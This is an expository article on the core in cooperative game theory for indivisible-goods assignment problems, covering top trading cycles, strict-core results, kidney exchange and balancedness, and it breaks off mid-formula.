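# The Core in Assignment Problems: When No Group Can Do Better on Its Own

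## The core and the ranking of bundles

The core is a concept from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can achieve by acting together. An outcome is in the core if no group of participants could break away and, using only what its members bring, make all of them better off. Economists developed the idea for markets in which traders exchange divisible goods, often with money to make up differences in value. It also applies when no money changes hands and the things being assigned cannot be divided, as when families swap homes, employees exchange shifts, conference organisers assign papers to reviewers, or students choose roommates. In such assignment problems, a person or procedure must decide who gets which objects, reviewers or companions, and cannot offer money to those who do badly.

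### Endowments and blocking

Each participant has an *endowment*, which is what she brings and could take away again if she left. In a house exchange it is her house, in a shift exchange it is the shifts on her roster, and among people looking for roommates it is her own company. An *assignment* specifies who gets what, within fixed limits such as one house per family or two people to a room. A *restricted assignment* does this for the members of one group only, using just their endowments and obeying the same limits. If Ann, Bea and Cai own one house each and nobody may hold two, Ann and Bea have two restricted assignments that house them both, since they can keep their own houses or swap them but cannot use Cai's.

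A group *blocks* an assignment if it has a restricted assignment that every member strictly prefers. The *core* is the set of assignments that no group blocks. A group can be any size. One person blocks if she prefers her endowment to what she received, and all the participants together block if some other assignment would be better for everyone. With n participants there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups to check, or 1,048,575 for twenty people.

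The *strict core* drops the requirement that every member of an objecting group gain. An assignment belongs to it if no group has a restricted assignment that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. This makes objections easier to raise, so the strict core is always contained in the core. With divisible goods the difference hardly matters, because a member who gains can usually give a little of the gain to those who broke even. Houses are indivisible, so members cannot share gains this way.

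*Stable allocations in discrete economies* (Echenique, Goel and Lee, 2022) gives a small example in which three people each bring a left and a right shoe. It compares two assignments that give person 3 the same two shoes. In the first, persons 1 and 2 each get the one they prefer of the two remaining combinations. In the second, each gets the one the other prefers. The second looks wasteful, yet it is in the core. Persons 1 and 2 cannot fix it by leaving together, because they would need both of the shoes person 3 brought, and person 3 gains nothing by joining them. Under the strict core, person 3 only has to be no worse off, so all three can object to the second assignment, and only the first is in the strict core.

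Papers name the two sets differently. Some, including those by Echenique and colleagues, call the core the *weak core* and the strict core the *strong core*. Echenique and colleagues also call a move that benefits every member a strong block, so, confusingly, the weak core is the set without strong blocks. Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) and Shapley and Shubik's *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition* (1963) use plain "core" for the version in which every member of a blocking group must gain, while other authors use it for the strict core. The statement "the core can be empty" may therefore be true in one paper and false in another, even for the same problem.

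### From Edgeworth to Gillies

The idea of the core is older than game theory. In 1881 the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth asked in *Mathematical Psychics* how far bargaining alone determines a trade. He called a contract a settlement if its parties could not all agree to change it, and a final settlement if, in addition, nobody could upset it by "recontract", dropping it for a deal with someone else. The HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract* explains that merely refusing an offer is not recontracting, because the trader needs an alternative, either another partner or the option of not trading at all. Between two isolated traders, Edgeworth's Robinson Crusoe and Friday, the final settlements range from the deal that Crusoe barely accepts to the one that Friday barely accepts.

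Edgeworth then put two buyers and two sellers in the market and showed that the ends of the range drop out. Suppose both sellers trade on the terms that suit them best, so that each buyer is almost indifferent between the deal and no deal. A buyer would prefer a deal of half the size to either, since the first units she receives are worth the most to her and the first units she gives up matter the least. One seller can therefore leave the other and make a half-size deal with each buyer. He sells as much as before, and the buyers gain enough to offer him slightly better terms, so all three come out ahead. In modern terms, the three of them block the original trades. As Edgeworth added more traders of each kind, the range shrank until only the trades of a perfectly competitive market remained. His argument depends on halving a deal, which is impossible with a house or a roommate.

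Game theorists reached the same set in a different way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) defined the solution of a game as a "stable set" of outcomes. No group can overturn an outcome in a stable set in favour of another in the set, and any outcome outside the set can be overturned by some group in favour of one inside it. Donald Gillies, a mathematics student at Princeton, studied these sets and their intersection in his 1953 thesis. An outcome that no group can overturn belongs to every stable set, and the core consists of all such outcomes.

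It is less clear who first treated the core as a solution in its own right. Shubik (1992), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, believed that his fellow student Lloyd Shapley had named it, and recalled pointing out himself that the idea was already in Edgeworth. Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing “Edgeworth Market Games”*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who credited Shapley's Princeton lectures of autumn 1953. Walker (2012), in *A Chronology of Game Theory*, gives the earliest date, listing a 1952 memorandum by Shapley beside Gillies's thesis. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, gives the latest, attributing the first definition to a 1955 paper. The more important step for assignments without money came in 1961, when Aumann extended the core to games without side payments (Walker 2012). Most of the earlier theory had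 assumed that members of a group could transfer gains to one another like cash.

### Three roommates

An assignment in the core need not exist. The standard example has three people and rooms for two, and Echenique and colleagues give it in this form. Person 1 would rather live with 2 than with 3. Person 2 would rather live with 3 than with 1, and person 3 would rather live with 1 than with 2. Everybody prefers any partner to living alone. There are four possible assignments:

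- 1 and 2 share, 3 lives alone. Person 2 prefers 3 to her present partner, and 3 prefers any partner to none. The pair 2 and 3 blocks.
- 2 and 3 share, 1 lives alone. Person 3 prefers 1, and 1 prefers company. The pair 3 and 1 blocks.
- 3 and 1 share, 2 lives alone. Person 1 prefers 2, and 2 prefers company. The pair 1 and 2 blocks.
- All three live alone. Any pair blocks.

The core is empty. Both members of each blocking pair are strictly better off, so the result does not depend on which version of the core one uses.

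The core can be empty only if there are at least three people, provided that everyone is free to keep her endowment. Suppose two people start from their endowments and move to another assignment whenever it is better for both. Each move makes both better off, so no assignment comes up twice, and because there are finitely many assignments, the moves must end. The final assignment is in the core because the two together do not block it and neither is worse off than with her endowment. With three people, a move that benefits two may hurt the third, and the moves can cycle forever. For example, if 1 and 2 are sharing, 2 and 3 block and share instead, then 3 and 1 do, and then 1 and 2 again.

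Money alone does not cure this. Shapley and Shubik describe a game in which any two of three players can claim three units between them, and all three together also get three. Let the players' shares be x₁, x₂ and x₃. No pair blocks only if each pair already holds at least what it could claim:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 3, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3.

Adding the three conditions counts every share twice, so twice the total must be at least 9. The total is only 3, so the core is empty. If each pair can claim only two units, twice the total must be at least 6. It is exactly 6, so the equal split is the only division in the core. If each pair can claim only one unit, many divisions are in the core. The core is empty when small groups can promise their members more per head than the whole group can deliver. Something similar happens among the roommates, where two people can give each other all that either wants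 from the arrangement, and the third has nobody left to pair with.

### From single items to bundles

The roommates rank single companions, and each gets at most one. When people receive several things, blocking depends on how they compare whole bundles, and hardly anyone could write out a full ranking of bundles. Coreno and Feng (2026), in *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation*, count 15,504 different sets of five shifts that a worker could draw from only twenty. Practical schemes therefore tend to collect a ranking of single items. For example, in the American programme that places new doctors in hospitals, each hospital ranks individual doctors, although it may care about the team as a whole. Turning such a list into a ranking of bundles requires a rule called a *preference extension*.

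Suppose someone ranks item a above b, and b above c. Whether she prefers a alone or b and c together depends on how she compares bundles. With *lexicographic preferences*, she chooses the bundle containing the best item that is in one bundle but not the other. She therefore takes {a}, however good b and c may be. With *additive preferences*, each item has a value and a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, so her choice depends on the values as well as the ranking. If a, b and c have values of 6, 3 and 2, she prefers {a}, by 6 to 5. If they have values of 4, 3 and 2, she prefers {b, c}, by 5 to 4.

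That one comparison can change the core completely. Suppose person 1 owns a, person 2 owns b and c, and both rank the items a, b, c. Person 2 values them at 6, 3 and 2, so she prefers a to b and c together. If person 1 values them at 4, 3 and 2, she prefers b and c together to a. They then block the assignment in which each keeps her own items, and the only assignment in the core is the swap. If person 1 has lexicographic preferences instead, she prefers a and blocks the swap by herself, so the only assignment in the core is the one with no trade. The endowments and the rankings of single items are the same in both cases, so no procedure that uses only this information can always choose an assignment in the core.

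A looser requirement is that preferences be *responsive*, meaning that swapping one item in a bundle for a better one always improves the bundle. Formally, for any bundle X and any two items y and z outside it, X together with y is better than X together with z exactly when y is better than z. This rules out complementarity, where an item's worth depends on which other items come with it, so a person who wants one left and one right shoe does not have responsive preferences. Three items form eight bundles, counting the empty one. If a person has responsive preferences and also likes more items better than fewer, ranking the items a, b, c from best to worst determines every comparison between bundles except {a} against {b, c}. With a fourth item d ranked last, the ranking does not even determine all comparisons between bundles of equal size, since either {a, d} or {b, c} could be better.

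*Dichotomous preferences* are the coarsest of the four. Each item is either acceptable or not, and a bundle is worth the number of acceptable items in it. A person with these preferences has no strict ranking of a, b and c. If only a is acceptable to her, she prefers {a} to {b, c}. If all three are acceptable, she prefers {b, c}. If only a and b are acceptable, she is indifferent between the two bundles.

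Additive preferences are responsive because replacing z by y changes the total by the difference between their values, whatever else the bundle holds. Lexicographic preferences are a special case of additive ones. If the worst item has value 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on, each item is worth more than all the items below it together, so comparing sums gives the same result as comparing best items first. Dichotomous preferences are also additive, with values of 1 and 0, and hence responsive if ties are allowed. Neither special case includes the other, since lexicographic preferences over a strict ranking never produce ties and dichotomous preferences over two or more items always do.

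The reverse implications do not hold. The values 4, 3 and 2 give additive preferences that are not lexicographic. Someone who prefers {a} to {b, c} but {b, c, d} to {a, d} violates no condition on swapping single items, so her preferences can be responsive. They cannot be additive, because adding d to both bundles raises both sums by the same amount and cannot reverse their order. A proof that the core is non-empty for all responsive preferences therefore covers the other three kinds, if it allows for ties. However, an example of an empty core with additive preferences does not show that the core can be empty with lexicographic or dichotomous ones.

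### Stability and fairness

People want an assignment in the core for two quite different reasons. The first is prediction, which is chiefly how Serrano treats the core. He holds that where people can form groups freely, we should not expect an outcome outside the core to last, and that an empty core means strong instability. Some evidence suggests that the prediction holds in practice. Walker notes Alvin Roth's 1984 finding that American hospitals, looking for a workable way to place interns, had developed a method in 1950 that produces an assignment in the core.

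The prediction rests on several assumptions. The people who would leave together must be able to find one another. This is easier for two people than for twenty, so Echenique and colleagues also consider a weaker kind of stability that checks only single people and pairs. The people who stay behind must be unable to spoil the departing group's plan. Those who leave must also not look far ahead. When 1 and 2 share a room, 2 gains by moving in with 3, but 3 then has reason to leave her for 1, and 2 ends up alone, worse off than if she had stayed. If 2 foresaw this, she might not move. The *bargaining set*, which Echenique and colleagues study as an alternative to the core, takes such responses into account. An objection upsets an assignment only if nobody has a good counter-objection.

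The second reason is fairness. If a group blocks an assignment, its members can complain that they get less than they could have secured by themselves as a group, and the complaint has weight even if they could not realistically leave. Public utilities and airports offer the clearest cases, though they involve money. Walker credits Gerald Faulhaber with showing in 1975 that a public enterprise's prices are free of cross-subsidy when the revenues lie in the core of the corresponding cost-sharing game. No group of customers then pays more than it would cost to serve that group by itself. In 1977 Stephen Littlechild and G. F. Thompson used the core and two other solutions from cooperative game theory to work out fair landing fees for Birmingham airport.

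This kind of fairness depends on what people bring. Suppose two people own one house each, can hold only one, and both prefer the first person's house. The only assignment in the core leaves them where they are, because the first person would block a swap by herself. The core therefore offers no remedy to anyone who considers the original ownership unjust. Envy-freeness, a fairness requirement that ignores endowments, holds when nobody prefers another participant's assignment to her own.

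## One house each

In the simplest market for indivisible goods, everyone owns one house, nobody wants a second, and no money changes hands. Owners only rank single houses, so no preference extension is needed. Lloyd Shapley and the economist Herbert Scarf described this *housing market* in 1974. Some real markets resemble it. Social housing tenants in the United Kingdom swap homes through "mutual exchange" schemes, and public employees in Turkey may swap posts with colleagues elsewhere, as Salman, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) note in *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*. The core of a housing market is never empty, and a short procedure always finds an assignment in it.

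### Top trading cycles

Shapley and Scarf credited the procedure, *top trading cycles* (TTC), to the mathematician David Gale. Every owner points to the owner of her favourite house, who may be herself. There is always at least one cycle, because there are finitely many owners and each points to someone, so following the arrows eventually leads back to an owner already passed. Each owner in a cycle takes the house she points to and leaves with it. The others then point to their favourites among the houses that remain, and so on until nobody is left.

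Take four owners with these rankings:

| Owner | Owns house | Ranking, best first | Receives house |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 3, then the rest in any order | 3 |
| c | 3 | 2, then the rest in any order | 2 |
| d | 4 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 |

In the first round, a, c and d all point to b, and b points to c. The only cycle is b and c, who swap houses and leave. In the second round, a prefers houses 2 and 3, but both are gone, so she points to d. The best remaining house for d is house 1, so d points to a, and the two swap.

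The result is in the core because no group can make every member better off by leaving and trading only its members' own houses. In any group, the member who left the procedure earliest, or any one of them if several left together, took her favourite among the houses still there. Any house she likes better went in an earlier round, and its original owner left in that same round. That owner cannot belong to the group, because none of its members left so early. The group therefore owns no house that she would prefer to the one she got, so it cannot block. The same argument covers all 15 groups that four owners can form, and every group in a larger market.

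### How many assignments are in the core

Roth and Postlewaite proved in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods* (1977) that if no owner is indifferent between any two houses, the strict core contains exactly one assignment, the one TTC finds.

The first half of their proof shows that no group can improve on the TTC assignment for one member without hurting another. The first member of the group to leave during TTC cannot do better, and without ties she can do equally well only by getting the same house. That house's owner must then be in the group too. The owner left in the same cycle, so the same reasoning applies to her, and in turn to everyone else in the cycle. The group therefore contains the whole cycle, and all the cycle's members get the same houses as under TTC. Repeating the argument for the remaining members shows that nobody gains.

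The second half shows that every other assignment fails. In any such assignment, there is an earliest cycle whose members do not all receive their TTC houses. Members of earlier cycles hold the same houses as under TTC, so nobody in this cycle can have a better house than her TTC house, and at least one has a worse one. If the members of this cycle leave together and trade among themselves, someone gains and nobody loses.

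The core can be larger. Roth and Postlewaite discuss an example of Shapley and Scarf's in which owners 1, 2 and 3 each own the house with the same number. Owner 1 ranks the houses 3, 2, 1, owner 2 likes house 1 best, and owner 3 ranks them 2, 3, 1. A three-way trade gives everyone her first choice. Yet the core also contains the assignment in which 1 and 2 swap and 3 keeps her own house. Owners 1 and 3 would prefer the three-way trade, but it requires house 2, whose owner already has her favourite and so cannot gain by joining them.

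After that swap, owner 1 lives in house 2 and can trade it directly with owner 3, which gives both their first choice. Roth and Postlewaite call an assignment stable if it would still be in the core when owners start from it, so this one is unstable. They show that the core always contains at least one stable assignment, and that every assignment in the strict core is stable. If people can keep trading, knowing that an assignment is in the core is not enough to predict that they will stop there.

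It is hard to test whether people who swap homes without a central procedure end up in the core, because nobody records their rankings. Salman and colleagues tried using the English register of social housing lettings for 2021–22, which gave them 18 local markets with 2,266 people. If each person could have any ranking, every outcome would pass, since everyone might like best the home she ended up with. They therefore assumed that people of the same observable type rank homes identically, and asked whether any such rankings would put the outcome in the core. Some markets passed and others failed, and the results depended on how they grouped people. They do not treat these results as a judgement on how England allocates social housing.

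### Prices without money

A housing market can also have an equilibrium. Each house has a price in tokens, and each owner sells her house and buys the best one she can then afford. The prices are in equilibrium if every house has exactly one buyer. TTC gives such prices, with houses in the same cycle priced equally and houses in later cycles priced lower. In the four-owner example, houses 2 and 3 might cost two tokens each and houses 1 and 4 one token each. Owner a would like house 2 but cannot afford it.

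Biró, Klijn and colleagues (2021) use numbers of this kind in *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* to describe the core, the equilibria and the strict core together. Here pᵢ is the number attached to the house that owner i brought.

- An assignment is in the core exactly when there are numbers such that pᵢ < pⱼ whenever owner i prefers house j to the one she received.
- It is an equilibrium if, in addition, each owner received a house with the same number as her own.
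- It is in the strict core if, further, pᵢ ≤ pⱼ whenever owner i likes house j exactly as much as the one she received.

The core condition rules out blocking groups because any such group would contain a ring of owners who each prefer the next owner's house to the one they received. The numbers would then have to rise at every step around the ring, which is impossible. Each condition concerns one owner and one house, so there are at most 400 conditions for twenty owners, compared with more than a million groups.

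In the three-owner example, the swap between 1 and 2 requires p₁ < p₃, because owner 1 prefers house 3 to house 2, and p₃ < p₂, because owner 3 prefers house 2 to her own. The values p₁ = 1, p₃ = 2 and p₂ = 3 satisfy both conditions, so the swap is in the core. It is not an equilibrium, because owner 1 gives up house 1, with p₁ = 1, and receives house 2, with p₂ = 3.

### What ties do

Now suppose owners 1 and 3 both want house 2 most. Owner 1's second choice is house 3, and owner 3's is house 1. Owner 2 likes houses 1 and 3 equally and prefers both to her own. Before TTC can start, someone must decide whether owner 2 points to owner 1 or owner 3. Either choice leads to an assignment in the core, because the proof above needs only that each owner gets one of her favourites among the remaining houses.

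However, the strict core is empty. If owner 1 gets house 2, owner 3 can offer owner 2 house 3 in exchange for house 2. Owner 3 gains, and owner 2 is no worse off. If owner 3 gets house 2, owner 1 can make the same kind of offer with house 1. If owner 2 keeps house 2, swapping with owner 1 or owner 3 benefits both parties. The conditions on the numbers also conflict. When owners 1 and 2 swap, owner 3 still wants house 2, so p₃ < p₂, but p₂ ≤ p₃ must also hold because owner 2 is indifferent between houses 1 and 3.

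Ties can also make the TTC result inefficient. When owners 1 and 2 swap houses, owner 3 keeps her own. She would rather have house 1, and owner 2 would be just as happy with house 3, so owner 3 could gain without making anyone worse off.

Biró and colleagues trace this example to the economist Jun Wako. In 1984 he proved that every assignment in the strict core is a market equilibrium. He later showed that the two sets coincide exactly when every owner likes all the equilibria equally well. The example has two equilibria, with house 2 going to owner 1 in one and to owner 3 in the other, and those two owners disagree about which is better. Wako also showed that the equilibria are the assignments to which no group can object if an indifferent person may join a group only when she would receive the same house as before. Under that rule owner 3 cannot recruit owner 2, who would have to move from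 house 1 to house 3.

Thomas Quint and Wako found a quick test for whether the strict core is empty. Each owner points to the owners of all her favourite houses. There is always a set of owners whose arrows stay within the set and let each member reach every other. If this set cannot be split into trading cycles, the strict core is empty. If it can, the test removes the set and repeats with the remaining owners. In the example, all three owners form such a set, but two of them accept only house 2, so the split is impossible and the strict core is empty.

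Whether an empty strict core is a real problem depends on whether an indifferent owner would help others to object. Balbuzanov and Kotowski (2017), in *Endowments, Exclusion, and Exchange*, doubt that she would. They argue that kindness is a poor explanation for helping, because helping one person very often harms another. Hidden side payments do not explain it either, because whoever would lose could also pay her to stay out. In the example, owner 2 has no reason of her own to prefer either neighbour.

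Some ties are shared by everyone, such as a tie between two identical dormitory rooms. Sandholtz and Tai (2026), in *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences*, study TTC with a fixed tie-breaking rule. They show that if everyone is indifferent between the same houses and no others, the outcome is never wasteful, it is in the strict core whenever the strict core is not empty, and no group can gain by misreporting its rankings. They also show that shared ties are the most general case in which this holds for every tie-breaking rule, with a technical proviso for the result on misreporting. The strict core can still be empty under shared ties. If houses 1 and 3 were identical flats, their owners would still compete for house 2, and the loser could still tempt owner 2.

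People can easily differ in which options they rank equally. Economists designed a TTC-based system for San Francisco's public schools, where families rank combinations of school and language programme. A family whose children already speak Cantonese may be indifferent between an immersion place and an ordinary one at the same school, while another family strongly prefers one of them. If so, the guarantees no longer hold.

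### Why TTC is hard to replace

An organiser who runs TTC has to ask people for their rankings, and they might lie. Roth (1982), in *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, showed that nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report. An owner's report does not affect the cycles that form without her. If she could obtain a house by pointing to it, the arrows from its owner lead back to her, so any cycle containing that owner also contains her. The house therefore stays available until she leaves, and she loses nothing by trying for better ones first. In the four-owner example, d cannot get house 2 with any report, because b and c trade whatever she says.

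Ma (1994), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Strict Core in a Market with Indivisibilities*, proved that when rankings are strict, only the TTC rule, which chooses the strict-core assignment, has three properties. It never gives anyone a house she likes less than her own, never leaves an assignment that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off, and never rewards anyone for misreporting her ranking.

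Later work weakened these requirements and still arrived at TTC. Ekici (2024), in *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects*, replaced the ban on waste with *pair efficiency*, which requires only that no two people would both gain by swapping their assigned houses. Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, changed the requirement about lying. They call a lie obvious if it improves the best or the worst result the liar could get, given everything the others might report. Every rule that is pair efficient and never leaves anyone worse off than with her own house already prevents obvious lies by individuals, so they extended the idea to groups, judging the best and worst results for all members together. TTC is the only rule that meets this group condition as well as the other two.

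Uniqueness has not always kept TTC in use. A New Orleans school district adopted a version of it in 2012 and dropped it after a year. Sandholtz and Tai quote the economist Parag Pathak, who says one reason was that it was difficult to explain.

### Kidney exchange

Some kidney patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but incompatible. In a kidney exchange programme, these patients swap donors. In the model, each patient is an owner and her donor is her house. She ranks the compatible donors of other patients, for instance by age.

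The important difference from the housing market is that the cycles must be short. Surgeons usually perform all the transplants in a cycle at once, so that no donor can back out after her own patient has received a kidney. A long cycle needs more surgical teams and operating rooms than most hospitals have. If only two-way swaps are possible, the market becomes the roommates problem, and three patients with the same circular preferences as the three roommates have an empty core. A three-way cycle would give each of them her first choice. If cycles of up to three are allowed, the core can still be empty, and no known method can quickly determine for every large pool whether it is empty.

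A limit on cycle size also removes the incentive guarantee. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, consider three modest requirements. An owner who likes her own house best keeps it. Two owners who like each other's houses best swap. If owner A ranks B's house second and B ranks A's house first, then A either gets her first choice or swaps with B. TTC is the only rule that meets all three and never lets an owner gain by lying about her preferences. Since TTC may need a cycle containing everyone, no rule can do both when cycles must be smaller than the whole market.

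European programmes put the number of transplants first, and the assignment with the most transplants may lie outside the core. Biró and colleagues point out that a group of patients from one country might then all have done better by exchanging among themselves. Maximising transplants can also leave a patient worse off for bringing a second donor. In one of their examples, patients 1, 2 and 3 exchange donors in a cycle, and patient 3 gets the donor she prefers. She then brings a second donor, who is compatible with patient 4. The programme can now arrange four transplants instead of three, by swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, but patient 3 gets a donor she likes less. Biró and colleagues prove that the strict core never penalises a patient in this way when rankings are strict and cycles can be of any length, but that it can when cycles are limited to three patients.

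They also estimated how many transplants would be lost by requiring a core assignment, using simulated pools of 20 to 150 patient–donor pairs, 50 pools of each size. With no limit on cycle length, choosing the core assignment with the most transplants reduced the number by less than 3% in pools of more than 50 pairs, and by about 1% in the largest pools. Requiring an equilibrium or a strict core assignment reduced it far more. They then counted how often a patient did worse after her donor moved up someone else's ranking. Across the pools of 30 pairs, with ties and cycles of at most three, this happened 4,549 times when the programme maximised transplants and 10 times when it chose from the core. The simulated rankings came from random scores. Real patients are more likely to want the same donors, so the loss in a working programme could be different.

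### Houses with several owners or none

The guarantee of a non-empty strict core also depends on each person owning exactly one house. Balbuzanov and Kotowski still assume that each person wants only one house, but they let people own several houses, own none or own houses jointly. In their smallest example, a king owns two houses and his two subjects own none. All three prefer house 1 to house 2. There are two sensible outcomes, each with the king in house 1 and one of the subjects in house 2. The strict core contains neither, because the king and the homeless subject can reassign house 2 to that subject without making the king worse off. The core contains both, but it also contains the assignment that leaves house 2 empty, since the king gains nothing by letting a subject live there.

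Balbuzanov and Kotowski propose treating ownership as the right to keep others out. A group can object to an assignment if some alternative makes every member strictly better off and harms only people whose current houses the group controls. When house 2 is empty, a subject can object by moving in, because nobody is harmed. When one subject lives there, the other cannot evict her, and the king has no reason to. This leaves only the two sensible outcomes.

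Control can extend along a chain. Suppose owner 2 lives in owner 1's house and has a lodger in her own. Owner 1 can threaten to evict owner 2 unless she evicts the lodger, so owner 1 indirectly controls owner 2's house. The *exclusion core* contains the assignments that survive all objections based on direct or indirect control. It is nonempty whenever each house has a definite set of owners who can act together, and it never contains a wasteful assignment. In the housing market with strict rankings, it is the same as the strict core. When everyone jointly owns all the houses, it consists of all assignments without waste.

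Conflicting claims can still leave the core empty. If two kings both want house 1 and each can evict anyone from either house, the king who does not have house 1 can always object. Balbuzanov and Kotowski deal with this by making rights depend on who lives in the house, so that a king can expel a peasant but not the other king.

In *Serial Top Trading Cycles and the Exclusion Core*, Klaus, Chen and Triêu (2026) show how to compute the exclusion core when each house belongs either to one person or to everyone. They put the participants in a priority order and run TTC, with each vacant public house pointing to the remaining person with the highest priority. A house becomes public if its owner leaves without it. In the kingdom, the king takes house 1 and leaves, and house 2 goes to whichever subject has priority. Running the procedure with every possible order produces exactly the assignments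 in the exclusion core. The procedure can also test a given assignment, by starting from it with each occupied public house pointing to its occupant. The assignment is in the exclusion core if and only if the procedure returns it unchanged. This holds for any priority order. Both results can fail if even one house belongs jointly to some, but not all, of the participants.

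## Several objects each

In a housing market, each owner brings one house and wants one. But workers who trade shifts usually have several to offer, and universities that exchange students send and receive whole groups. Suppose instead that each person can own any number of different objects and end up with any number, including none. An assignment divides all the objects among the participants, and a group that leaves may divide its members' objects among them in any way. Whether the core is empty then depends on how people compare bundles of objects.

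### Preferences that put one object next

TTC needs every participant to point to a single object. With bundles, this makes sense only if one of the remaining objects always matters more to her than all the others together. Lexicographic preferences have this property, and so does the larger class that Fujita, Lesca and colleagues (2018) study in *A Complexity Approach for Core-Selecting Exchange under Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences*.

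Their example is a meal. A diner likes beef best, then cake, then white wine. If her preferences are lexicographic, this list settles every comparison. Now replace the white wine with red. With the beef she prefers the red wine to the cake, but without the beef she prefers the cake. Her ranking of bundles, best first, is:

- beef, cake and wine
- beef and wine
- beef and cake
- beef
- cake and wine
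- cake
- wine

Such preferences are *conditionally lexicographic*. The diner compares two bundles by following a tree of questions, starting with which bundle contains the beef. If both do, she asks about the wine next, and if neither does, she asks about the cake. When she reaches an object that only one bundle contains, she prefers that bundle. Coreno and Feng give an equivalent definition without the tree. For any bundle Y a person already has and any set X of other objects, X contains one object that she would rather add to Y than all the rest of X together.

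The class is much larger than the lexicographic one. Three objects allow 6 lexicographic rankings of bundles and 12 conditionally lexicographic ones, and four objects allow 24 and 576. The class also allows some complementarity. The diner's preferences are not responsive, because whether she prefers cake to red wine depends on whether she has the beef. Coreno and Feng show that the only preferences that are both responsive and conditionally lexicographic are the lexicographic ones. Under conditionally lexicographic preferences, two lesser objects can never outweigh a better one.

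### Augmented top trading cycles

Fujita and colleagues' procedure, *augmented TTC*, splits each owner into as many copies as she has objects and gives each copy one of them. The copies then trade like separate owners in a housing market, except that all copies of one owner point to the same object, the best remaining addition to what she has already received. An owner therefore receives at most one object per round and ends with as many objects as she brought.

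In their example, three owners bring four objects:

- Owner 1 owns o₁ and o₄. She likes o₁ best. Once she has it, she wants o₂, then o₃, then o₄. Without it, she would want o₃ next.
- Owner 2 owns o₂ and likes o₄ best.
- Owner 3 owns o₃. She likes o₁ best and, if she cannot have it, o₄.

In round 1, both copies of owner 1 point to o₁, and so does owner 3. Owner 2 points to o₄. The only cycle is the copy of owner 1 that holds o₁ and points to it, so owner 1 keeps o₁.

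In round 2, owner 1's other copy, which holds o₄, points to o₂, the best addition to o₁. Owners 2 and 3 both point to o₄. Owners 1 and 2 therefore swap o₄ and o₂.

In round 3, only o₃ remains, and owner 3 keeps it. Owner 1 ends with {o₁, o₂}, owner 2 with {o₄} and owner 3 with {o₃}.

If owner 3 traded o₃ for owner 1's o₄, both would be better off than with no trade. But owners 1 and 2 would block that assignment, because owner 1 prefers {o₁, o₂} to {o₁, o₃} and owner 2 prefers o₄ to o₂.

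### Why the result is in the strict core

Fujita and colleagues prove that augmented TTC always ends in the strict core if everyone has conditionally lexicographic preferences. Suppose a group could leave with a restricted assignment that makes no member worse off than under augmented TTC. The proof shows, round by round, that this assignment must give every member the same bundle as augmented TTC, so nobody gains by leaving.

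Suppose Ann, a member of the group, receives an object in round 1. It is her favourite of all the objects, and any bundle without it would be worse for her, so the group's plan must also give it to her. As in a housing market, the object's original owner must then belong to the group, and so, in turn, must everyone else in the cycle.

Now suppose that, for all rounds before round t, the plan gives members every object they received, and any cycle with one member in it consists entirely of members. Let Ann receive an object o in round t. Every object before o on her path through the tree has already left the market. She received some of these herself, and the plan gives her those as well.

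The rest went to other people, and the plan cannot give Ann any of them. Suppose it gave her one, q. Then the group would include q's original owner and everyone else in the cycle in which q changed hands, including Bea, who received q. But the plan gives Bea everything she received in earlier rounds, including q, and two people cannot both have it.

The plan and augmented TTC therefore agree on every object that Ann asks about before o. If the plan left out o, that difference would decide her comparison, and she would be worse off. So the plan gives her o, which means the original owner of o belongs to the group, and so does the rest of the cycle.

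After the last round, the plan gives every member at least her entire current bundle. Members traded only with each other, so these bundles already contain everything the group brought. The plan therefore cannot give any member more, and it is the assignment they already have.

The procedure is fast because each round removes at least one object. It also quickly tests whether any exchange could help somebody without hurting anyone else, since it leaves everyone with their endowment exactly when no such exchange exists. With additive preferences, the same question is NP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly for every large market.

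### When two objects outweigh a better one

Additive values break the proof at its first step. Consider three owners with these values:

| Owner | Owns | Value of p | Value of q | Value of r | Value of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | p | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | q, r | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Owner 1 points to p, and owners 2 and 3 point to x. Owners 1 and 2 swap and leave, and owner 3 keeps q and r. Owner 1 gets a value of 5 and owner 3 gets 2. If owners 1 and 3 had instead traded x for q and r, owner 1 would have got 8 and owner 3 would have got 10. Both would have been strictly better off, so the result is in neither the core nor the strict core. The proof relies on a bundle without someone's favourite object being worse for her, but owner 1 prefers q and r together to p.

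The market does have a core assignment, which the algorithm misses. Let owner 1 have q and r, let owner 3 have x, and let owner 2 keep p. Owner 1 could do better only with p and at least one of q and r, so she would need both of the other owners. But owners 2 and 3 would each need x to gain, and only one of them can have it, so the three cannot all gain. Without owner 1, the other two have no x to trade, so no group can block the assignment.

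Other additive markets have no core assignment. We cannot distinguish these cases by trading one object at a time, so proving that the core is non-empty requires a different method.

### Scarf's balancedness condition

Herbert Scarf gave a general condition in 1967 that guarantees a non-empty core. Imagine that people divide their time among several groups. A family of groups is *balanced* if each group S can have a weight δ(S), zero or more, such that for every person i

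Σ δ(S) = 1, summing over the groups S in the family that contain i.

Each group's weight is the share of time it operates, and each person's time across their groups adds up to exactly one. The pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 1} form a balanced family, with a weight of ½ each.

Now choose a target level of satisfaction uᵢ for each person, and write u for the whole list. Let V(S) contain every list whose targets for the members of S the group can meet by itself. A game is balanced if, for every balanced family,

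u ∈ V(S) for every group S in the family ⇒ u ∈ V(N),

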